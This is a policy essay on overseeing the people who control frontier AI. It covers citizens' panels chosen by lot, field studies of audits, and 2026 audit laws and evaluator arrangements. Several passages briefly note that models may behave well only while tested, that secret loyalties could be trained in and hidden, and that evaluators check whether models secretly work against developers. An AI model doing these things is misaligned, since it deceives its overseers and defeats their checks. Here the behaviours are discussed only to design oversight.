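John McCormick and Samuel Bagg propose a narrower use for selection by lot. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), McCormick proposes a modern version of the Roman tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens against the nobility. Elected politicians would still govern, but a lottery would choose 51 Americans to serve as tribunes for a single one-year term, excluding the wealthy and people who had held high office. During that year the tribunes could block one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, and could start impeachment proceedings against officials.

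In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), Bagg argues that selection by lot is safer for oversight than for lawmaking. Lawmaking involves hundreds of choices about the agenda, the options, the experts and the wording, and powerful people can try to influence each of them. An oversight panel can be limited to a single question, such as whether an official broke a rule to help a friend. Its members don't need to invent a policy, and their main qualification is that they have no ties to the people under review.

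Guerrero could answer that an overseer can only apply the rules it is given, and an industry that controls the legislature will write weak ones. This gap is serious for AI, because the company head in the private-access case may have broken no law. An oversight panel would need a standard broader than criminal law, such as a duty to disclose who has access to the strongest models and why. Elected lawmakers could write that standard, and the panel could judge whether a controller had met it. Bagg's division of labour seems the better fit for frontier developers, because the people with the most to hide also have the most expertise to offer a lawmaking assembly.

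### Luck and leaders' hubris

Selection by lot may also change how people behave once they have power, because they know that someone else could just as well be in charge. Someone who has beaten every rival for a post can easily conclude that it is a reward for exceptional merit.

Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh, Katja Rost and Thomas Ehrmann tested this idea in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020). In a computer-based laboratory experiment with several hundred people, some participants became group leaders through competition, a pure lottery, or a lottery among people who had done well in the competition. The researchers looked at overconfidence and whether leaders used their position for their own benefit. Overconfident leaders chosen by competition alone showed the most hubris, and adding a lottery to the competition reduced it.

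The result for the mixed method is the most useful, since that method keeps some selection for ability. But the leaders in the experiment held minor power for a short time over people they barely knew. A founder who has run a company for ten years, praised by employees and investors, may have stopped thinking about luck long ago. The experiment supports trying a partial lottery for junior or temporary leadership posts, where a mistake would do little harm, but it doesn't show how a lottery winner would behave with control of a frontier model.

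### How a faction might capture a panel

The size of a panel matters a great deal. As an illustration, suppose that 30% of the eligible pool favours a particular faction, perhaps because their savings are in the company's shares. If a fair draw picks n people from a large pool and a share p favours the faction, the chance that the faction gets a majority is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

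C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. For a panel of 11, the faction needs six members and gets them about 8% of the time. For a panel of 101 it needs 51, and gets them about once in 77,000 draws.

An organiser who could secretly repeat the draw would need only about 13 attempts on average to get a friendly panel of 11. The draw therefore has to happen in public, with a method that outsiders can verify.

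A larger panel gives much less protection if the pool is skewed. Most modern panels invite people at random but seat only those who agree to come. For the UK's climate assembly in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. If people who favour the faction are twice as likely to accept as everyone else, their share rises from 30% of those invited to 46% of the volunteers (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7)).

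| Faction's share of the pool | Chance of a majority on a panel of 11 | Chance of a majority on a panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 0.0013% |
| 46%, after uneven acceptance | 40% | 22% |

Organisers usually correct for age, sex, education and region, and the UK assembly also balanced its members' views on climate change. They could also ask volunteers whether they own shares in AI companies. Compulsory service, as for trial juries, would reduce the problem further, though it is hard to require someone to give up a year of work.

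The draw also doesn't protect members from pressure afterwards. In this example, the faction would typically start with three supporters on a panel of 11 and need three more for a majority. On a panel of 101, it would typically start with 30 and need 21 more. Bribing or threatening 21 people without anyone reporting it is much harder than doing the same to three, but a persuasive AI system of the kind that Hackenburg and colleagues tested could talk to all 101 members at once. A panel reviewing an AI company would be unwise to use that company's chatbot to summarise the evidence.

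Athens drew jurors on the morning of the trial, which left less time to pressure them. A panel that has to understand an AI company will need weeks or months. It could keep its members' names confidential until it reports, and vote in secret. A law could also forbid members from accepting money or jobs from the company for some years afterwards.

### Citizens' panels on AI

AI companies and governments have mostly asked members of the public to advise on products and policy, and have not asked them to judge the people in charge.

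Meta has run some of the largest exercises, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. They read briefing material, talked in small online groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Many were comfortable with human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. At a later forum in 2024, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a similar joint forum for several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

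These forums recruit samples that resemble the population, which is similar but not identical to selection by lot. Meta chose the subject and promised to consider the results, but had no duty to follow them. The questions did not cover whether Mark Zuckerberg should keep majority control of the company.

Two other developers made changes after consulting the public, although they used surveys and online voting rather than juries. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added a principle about respect for disability rights to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from several countries, compared their answers with its published rules for model behaviour, and changed some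 of the rules where the two differed. Each company decided which suggestions to adopt.

During its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, Belgium drew 60 residents by lot to spend three weekends discussing AI. They made recommendations for European policy, but no EU institution had to accept them. In Britain in 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together a "People's Panel" of 11 to follow the events around the government's AI Safety Summit. This panel could also only advise. A panel this small can offer ordinary people's reactions, but its votes are a poor guide to what the country thinks.

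None of these exercises could bind its sponsor, but that was a design choice. Bodies chosen by lot have had more formal power on other subjects. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia promised to put its citizens' assembly's proposal for a new voting system directly to a referendum, and did. Nearly 58% of voters supported it, short of the 60% the government required. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. A controller can easily make such a promise before knowing what the panel will recommend, but a legal duty with a deadline and a court to enforce it is harder to escape.

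### Competence and steering

A panel of ordinary people drawn by lot can decide whether a company head told the truth about who had access, if it can compare her statement with the access logs. Trial juries make similar judgments about complicated frauds. Critics of lot often doubt that ordinary people can understand AI, and on many questions they are right. Even the Athenians did not draw their generals by lot, and a random panel would have trouble choosing between two methods for testing a model's behaviour.

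Group decisions can be better than individual ones. If each of 101 members has a 55% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if a misleading briefing leaves each member with only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong about 84% of the time. Members who hear the same briefing also tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit of a larger group will usually be smaller than calculated here.

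This makes steering by the organisers a more serious objection than ignorance. Whoever runs a panel can influence which question it hears, which experts appear, how long they speak and who drafts the final report. Recruitment can also fail to be random. In 2018 Ireland's citizens' assembly had to remove seven members because a recruiter for the polling company RED C had found them through personal contacts.

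A company that sponsors its own panel has a reason to choose comfortable questions. An independent body should run the draw for an oversight panel, and the company and its critics should each be able to nominate witnesses. The members also need the power to call their own witnesses and to extend the inquiry when an answer doesn't satisfy them. With these rules, the company won't control everything the panel hears, though it will still know far more than the panel does.

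### Secrecy and the lack of re-election

A panel member with access to an AI company's secrets could leak a model's design to a competitor, or details of a cyber weakness to a criminal. Larger panels resist capture better, but they also increase the risk of a leak because more people see the secrets.

Courts already let members of the public see sensitive evidence. In the United States, a federal grand jury of 16 to 23 people hears evidence in secret and decides whether prosecutors may charge someone with a serious crime. Trial jurors may also see classified evidence without a security clearance. Most questions about a controller's conduct require less sensitive material than an expert review of a model would. A panel could see who has special access, when each approval was given and the stated reason, without seeing the model's code. If some evidence is too dangerous to share, an evaluator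 with a security clearance could examine it and answer the panel's questions.

The lack of re-election is harder to deal with. Members who know they can never serve again have no career in the job to protect, so from the first day they are in the position of Barro's politician in his last term. Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), also questions the authority of an assembly chosen by lot. She argues that if it makes law, the rest of the public must obey people they did not choose and cannot remove. In her view, no individual has a reason to accept the members' decision just because they resemble the population as a whole.

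Lafont's objection applies most strongly to lawmakers chosen by lot. A panel that can only investigate, publish and refer cases leaves the final decision to a court or an elected body, so citizens don't have to defer to it blindly. Sanctions for bribery and an audit of members' finances after they serve would cover the worst misconduct. Punishing members for an unpopular judgment would go too far, because a controller with friends in government could use the threat against an honest panel.

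### A company head chosen by lot

A random draw from the whole population would be a bad way to choose the head of a frontier developer. The job requires rare skills, and because only one person is chosen, no colleagues could make up for a bad pick. The Athenians had similar reasons for electing their generals.

Drawing from a shortlist of qualified people makes more sense. Suppose 2% of qualified people are dangerous, but they want the job more than others do and make up 10% of applicants. Inviting qualified people at random, instead of waiting for applications, would cut the risk from 10% to 2% if everyone accepted. Evidence from Berger and his colleagues suggests that a draw might also reduce hubris. But a founder who controls the shortlist may fill it with allies, and then the draw will make no difference. A draw also requires a vacancy, and most of today's controllers already hold their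 posts.

The Republic of Venice also combined lot with voting. From 1268, alternating rounds of the two produced the 41 electors who chose the doge, its head of state. Lot made it hard to predict who the electors would be, so candidates couldn't easily buy votes in advance, but people still judged who was fit for the office. An AI company could draw a selection committee by lot from a larger group of directors, staff and outside experts. That would weaken a founder's control over the choice of successor without leaving the final decision to chance.

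### A company oversight jury

Selection by lot suits this role much better. A jury of several dozen members of the public could sit for a few months, with power to question the company's head, read access logs and publish its findings. In the private-access case, the jury would only need to find the eight accounts and ask why they existed. Embedded evaluators could supply the technical evidence. Unlike the staff who now read the logs, the jurors would have no shares to protect and no hope of promotion.

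The jury's power would have to come from law. If a company created a jury in its own charter, a founder with enough votes could abolish it if they disliked its questions. The law should also specify what happens after an adverse finding, because a jury that could only write a report would have little more power than Meta's forums. For example, the law could require the board to respond publicly within 30 days and allow a regulator to suspend the disputed access in the meantime.

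The weak point of a jury chosen by lot is misconduct that leaves no clear record. If the company's head had ordered engineers to build a secret loyalty into the AI, the jury would depend on someone else to find it. Protecting employees who want to speak to the jury directly would help.

### A public review panel

Some questions concern a whole society, such as whether police should use AI to predict crimes, or how many officials must approve an order before AI systems carry it out. A panel of 100 or more people could examine these at length and would reflect the public better than a small jury. Because such questions involve policy as well as facts, the panel should normally advise rather than decide. The legislature could be required to vote on its recommendations or, as in British Columbia, to put them to a referendum.

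In the automated-orders case, a panel could review samples of the orders the head of government sent to the AI systems. It might notice that the cuts to benefits fell only on opposition regions. But her government might run the draw and hold the records. It would be safer for a court or an electoral commission to run the draw, and arrangements for an independent body to receive its own copy of the order logs would need to be in place before the automation began.

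## What field studies show about audits

An audit is an examination of records, systems and conduct against a stated standard by someone other than the people examined. Courts, voters and juries can only judge conduct they know about, and auditors supply much of that knowledge. Ordinary records don't easily show whether audits also make people behave better, because inspectors tend to go where they already suspect wrongdoing. Economists have avoided this problem by studying audits assigned at random to village road projects in Indonesia, local governments in Brazil and factories in India.

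### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) followed 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave each village an average of about $8,900, and an elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. After the villages won funding but before they started building, Olken's staff told randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

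To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of the road with the village's accounts. Some sand always blows away or gets lost, so he corrected the estimates using four short test roads he had built, where he knew nothing had been stolen. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

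The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 20%. In one of Olken's calculations for the roads alone, the effect is smaller and could be due to chance. The results are more consistent when he includes related work such as culverts and retaining walls. Villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, which suggests that the expectation of an audit made the difference. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken calculated that the savings more than justified the cost of the audits.

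About a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which rarely proved a crime. The audits had the most effect on village heads who faced an election within two years. Some misconduct may have shifted to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. The audits raised by about 14 percentage points the chance that a relative of the project's head had paid work on the road.

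Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In some villages, his staff handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the building team accounted for its spending, and in others they added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither method reduced total missing spending by more than about three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers wanted the pay they were owed, but the invitations had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. A better road benefits everyone, so each villager could leave checking the materials to someone else. Users of an AI system may similarly complain when it fails them but have little reason to investigate who else has access to it.

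### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery, and invited journalists and political parties to watch. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each place, checking how the local government had used federal money. They examined accounts and inspected building works and public services. The government published a summary of each report and sent the full version to prosecutors and the local legislature.

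In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used the lottery to test how voters responded to this information. They compared 205 first-term mayors whose audits came out before the October 2004 elections with 168 whose audits came out afterwards. On average, the early audits made no clear difference to re-election, but voters did respond to what the auditors found. Publishing a report before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points if it listed two corruption violations, and by almost 14 points if it listed three.

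Local radio made the effect of audits stronger. In places with one station, two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by about 11 percentage points. Where there was local radio and the auditors found no corruption, the mayor's chance rose by 17 points. An honest leader can therefore benefit from an audit, as long as people hear about it and trust the auditor.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) examined the effects of audits in later years. By early 2015 the lottery had picked 1,949 municipalities, 272 of them more than once. In each round, the study compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. An earlier audit reduced corruption by about 8% but had no clear effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents. It also made a later police crackdown or conviction of a mayor 20% more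 likely, an increase of only half a percentage point because such cases were rare. This increase occurred mainly in municipalities with a judicial district.

The audits probably reduced corruption by more than the estimated 8%, because they also influenced neighbouring mayors. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. Avis and colleagues found no such effect in places without local media. They repeat a blogger's story that one mayor left town in a small plane after the radio announced a neighbouring mayor's arrest.

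To find out why mayors behaved better, Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how mayors and voters respond to audits. They used it to estimate how much corruption there would be if audits did not change the risk of legal action, and then if audits did not change the risk that voters would find out. They attribute about 72% of the reduction in corruption to fear of legal sanctions and 28% to fear of losing votes. Voters' choice of more honest mayors accounts for less than 1%, partly because few mayors in the sample had won re-election after an audit. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, and simpler comparisons were too imprecise to confirm them. Still, the results suggest that audits deter corruption much more when prosecutors and judges can use the findings.

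Mayors also need to believe that an audit is likely. In a separate experiment that Avis and colleagues describe, the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. Audits can be less effective when mayors know exactly when they will happen. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption at first, but the effect faded in later rounds. Brazilian mayors couldn't plan around the audits in the same way because they didn't know when the lottery would pick them.

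### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Public employees carried out the audits in Indonesia and Brazil. Many companies instead hire and pay a private auditor, who has a reason to keep the client happy. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from such an auditor to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

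*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that about 29% of audits falsely reported a factory's pollution as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, perhaps because a very low reading would have looked suspicious. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than the cost of measuring the pollution properly, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings.

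The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half of the 473 eligible factories and assigned each an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings. Everyone knew about these "back-checks", but not which factories the engineers would visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

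Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives and not just from choosing more honest auditors. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much factories differ from one another. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

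The experiment introduced all these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that the old three-year limit was not enough. Changing auditors regularly may do little good if the next auditor also needs to please the factory.

### Arthur Andersen and the reforms of 2002

A large accounting firm's audits can be unreliable even though it has a reputation to protect. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited the US energy company Enron. Enron hid debts and inflated its profits, partly through partnerships run by its own finance chief, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from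 its work on the company.

Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm remained. Its collapse left only four very large accounting firms, which makes it harder for a government to threaten any of them with closure. The same problem might arise if only two or three firms could audit AI companies.

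Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that inspects auditors and can fine them. The Act also banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. However, the company still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors, but Congress did not require it.

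Evidence suggests that the new inspections helped. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Act, and that they had generally done worse work than those that stayed. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some governments blocked American inspectors, so he could compare auditors who faced inspection with those who did not. Those who faced it were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. Neither study used random assignment, so other differences between the auditors could explain part of the results.

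Inspectors can also leak their plans. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that its regulator intended to inspect, and used them to improve the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector should therefore announce how likely a check is but keep its target secret.

### Which conditions carry over to AI companies

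These cases suggest that an audit is most likely to change conduct when the people being audited can't choose or pay the auditor, they know that an inspection is likely, the findings reach a forum that can act, and the auditor can measure conduct against a clear standard. No study tested each of these conditions separately. Olken's audits reduced theft even when prosecution was unlikely, so an audit can be useful even if one condition is weak.

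A regulator could fairly easily separate auditors' pay from the frontier developers they audit by charging each developer a fee, then choosing and paying the auditors itself. Finding independent people would be harder, because many experts on the newest models have worked for one of the few developers or hope to. An auditor paid by the regulator needn't fear losing a client, but one who wants a job at the developer still has a reason to be lenient. Banning auditors from taking such a job for a year or two would help, although it might put off some of the best candidates.

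Choosing which companies to audit by lottery makes little sense when there are so few frontier developers. Brazil had about 5,500 municipalities and couldn't inspect them all, but a regulator could audit every frontier developer every year. Random checks would be more useful inside each company, where there may be too many accounts, training runs and access logs to examine in full.

As an illustration, suppose an auditor checks a random 20% of the accounts that have unusually wide permissions. In the private-access case, the chance of picking at least one of the eight friends' accounts is

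1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 83%.

Random checks are much weaker against a single hidden act. If the company head ordered a secret loyalty to be added to a model in one training run, a check of 20% of the runs would have only a 20% chance of including that run, and the auditor might still not recognise the loyalty. Both calculations assume that the company gives the auditor a complete list. The engineers in Gujarat could measure pollution at the factory themselves. An AI auditor would need a similarly independent source of evidence, such as a copy of the logs that the company head can't edit.

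Audits of AI companies need a forum that can act on their findings at least as much as audits of Brazilian mayors did. The mayors had to worry about voters as well as judges. Heads of AI companies face no public vote, so holding them to account would depend more on regulators and courts. In the automated-orders case, even a damning audit would achieve little if the head of government also controlled the prosecutors.

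A clear standard is the hardest condition to meet. An auditor can check who had access to a model, whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether anyone deleted records. Measuring whether a model has a secret loyalty or could help someone seize power is much harder. A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to report results just below it, as Gujarat's auditors did. A test of an AI system may become too easy within months, while a pollution limit can stay the same for years. Regulators would need to update the tests often. This would make results harder to compare over time and give companies repeated chances to argue for easier tests.

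Evidence can also disappear faster at an AI company. Olken's engineers could dig into a road months after the village finished it, but a company can replace a model or delete its logs in minutes. A yearly visit would miss much of this evidence. Embedded evaluators could save it as the work happens, though they may become friendly with the people they check. Back-checks by a separate team would help detect this, if the company had to keep the exact model version the evaluators tested.

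Olken's audits reduced missing spending by about 30%, a very good result for small thefts across hundreds of villages. A similar reduction in attempts to seize power with AI would still leave a serious danger, since one success could be enough. An audit would be useful against such attempts mainly if it found the preparations while a regulator or court could still stop them.

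## Outside audits of AI companies

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Members of Congress proposed a national audit law. Most of these plans are meant to prevent disasters an AI model might cause, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. They focus much less on what a company's leaders themselves do with the model.

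### What an auditor can examine

An audit of the model tests what it can do and how it tends to behave. An audit of the safeguards tests measures such as filters that refuse dangerous requests and software that monitors users. A compliance audit compares the company's conduct with its published safety policy. An audit of internal use examines what the company's leaders and staff do with the model, including versions the company doesn't sell.

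Auditing how a company uses AI internally matters most for holding the people who control the AI to account, because the head of a company with a well-tested model could still give her friends a copy without the filters.

Tests of models also have technical limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, explains that tests become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warns that models increasingly notice when someone is watching them, so a model may behave well only during the test. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, thinks there is strong evidence that current systems aren't pursuing some very long-term goal when they cheat on a task. An audit of internal use depends less on this young science, because most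 of its evidence is ordinary company records. People can falsify records, so the auditor has to compare several kinds.

### What the private-access case would require

An auditor looking for the eight friends' accounts in the private-access case would first need a list of every version of the model and of the computers that run it. The auditor could check that list against computing bills. Suppose the company's chips spent 1 million hours running models last month, and the logs of known accounts cover 960,000 of them. The company would have to explain the other 40,000. This check could reveal a large secret hacking campaign, but eight people asking for investment advice might use too little computing for anyone to notice.

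The auditor would also need to know who holds each account, what it allows, who approved it and why. Comparing the accounts with the payroll and customer contracts should identify the eight friends, who are neither staff nor customers. The auditor could then read some of their sessions. To protect other users' privacy, it would be sensible to check times, permissions and amounts of use first, and to open conversations only where these look odd.

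Training data and instructions would show whether the friends' version differed from the one the company tested. A little extra training can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and standing instructions that users never see can change its behaviour. The auditor would need a record of each change and who ordered it. These records might also expose a secret loyalty, though an engineer could hide the training examples that instilled it among millions of others.

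Someone must have created the eight accounts, and a security engineer may have asked about them. The auditor should interview these people without their managers present and compare their answers. They are unlikely to speak freely if the company head can fire them for it.

### State laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to the law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Act's audit rule covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, they must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to report whether they have substantially complied with the Act and to assess their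 internal controls. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document their safety work to requiring them to demonstrate it.

The framework has to cover risks from internal use, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). That seems to include the private-access case, but the Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It counts only the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime "without meaningful human oversight". The eight friends direct the model themselves, so their search for weaknesses in rivals' computers is under human oversight. An auditor who discovered the search might have no reason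 under the Act to report it.

California chose a voluntary system. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI. No developer has to hire one, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company may pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. The verifier must report to the state each year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but nobody has to publish its findings about a particular company.

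A developer might still want such an audit because, if someone sues it over harm from its AI, the court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of the bill that would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. Legislators dropped the commission in August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still considered a state system for verifiers premature. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presents the voluntary system as flexible.

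Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws. A registry can help clients and journalists find auditors, but being listed is weak evidence of an auditor's skill or independence.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. NPR points out that the Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them.

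A code of practice that accompanies the Act is stricter. It specifies when a company needs an independent assessment (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Companies can skip this in some cases, for example if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

The European Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the EU's system the strongest in force. However, the Act mostly applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that only a company head and her friends can use.

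### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It sorts developers into tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
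| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A weak policy is easy to follow, so a compliance audit alone can reward a company for promising little. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the verifier would fill this gap by judging whether the company's framework is good enough, while the compliance auditor certifies that the company follows it. "Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because a developer could defend a very dangerous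 model by predicting enormous benefits.

The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would send its report to the Department of Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate a softer version first. The company would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would then have a week to judge them. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for obstructing this process. It sets none specifically for failing to make a recommended correction, although later regulations might add one.

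If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model, including its use inside the company or by particular people. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully broke such an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill's other penalties fall mainly on the company, so this is the only serious one that company heads would face personally.

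The bill would cover part of the private-access case. Giving outsiders accounts on a new model seems to count as deploying it, so the company would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. The company head could avoid this by claiming that her friends were testers. If she cited security and had them agree to secrecy, she could send the report to the government and postpone publication. The report wouldn't have to name the eight people. A verifier who came across them would still have to connect their activities to a catastrophe.

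The thresholds leave a larger gap, because a developer enters the higher tiers only if both its revenue and its spending are high enough. A developer that spent $20 billion on a model, sold nothing and kept the model for a few insiders would not have to undergo a compliance audit or a verifier's assessment. The Illinois law has the same gap because it also relies on revenue. A threshold based on spending alone, or on a model's abilities alone, would close the gap.

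The bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the bill's targets. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws survive, but by late November she hadn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

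Technology companies want a single set of national rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group, warned that differing state rules would burden smaller businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected even to an earlier draft's three-year limit on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If a federal law proved weak, states would need some way to correct it.

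Congress hasn't passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent it to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a combined package. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming Democratic committee leaders oppose a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

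### The White House Accord and company arrangements

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (which now includes xAI) signed the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord morally binding, but no law enforces it. CNBC notes that the funding, access and reporting arrangements for outside evaluators remain unsettled.

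Anthropic had already chosen its first embedded evaluators. They come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and they test safeguards and whether models behave in line with human values. NPR reports that they will have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pays for this work directly and justifies doing so by the work's urgency, but it thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace company money. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's products, so a harsh report could hurt Accenture too. The two companies' press releases didn't mention this conflict.

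OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess the models' behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring during its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
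- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

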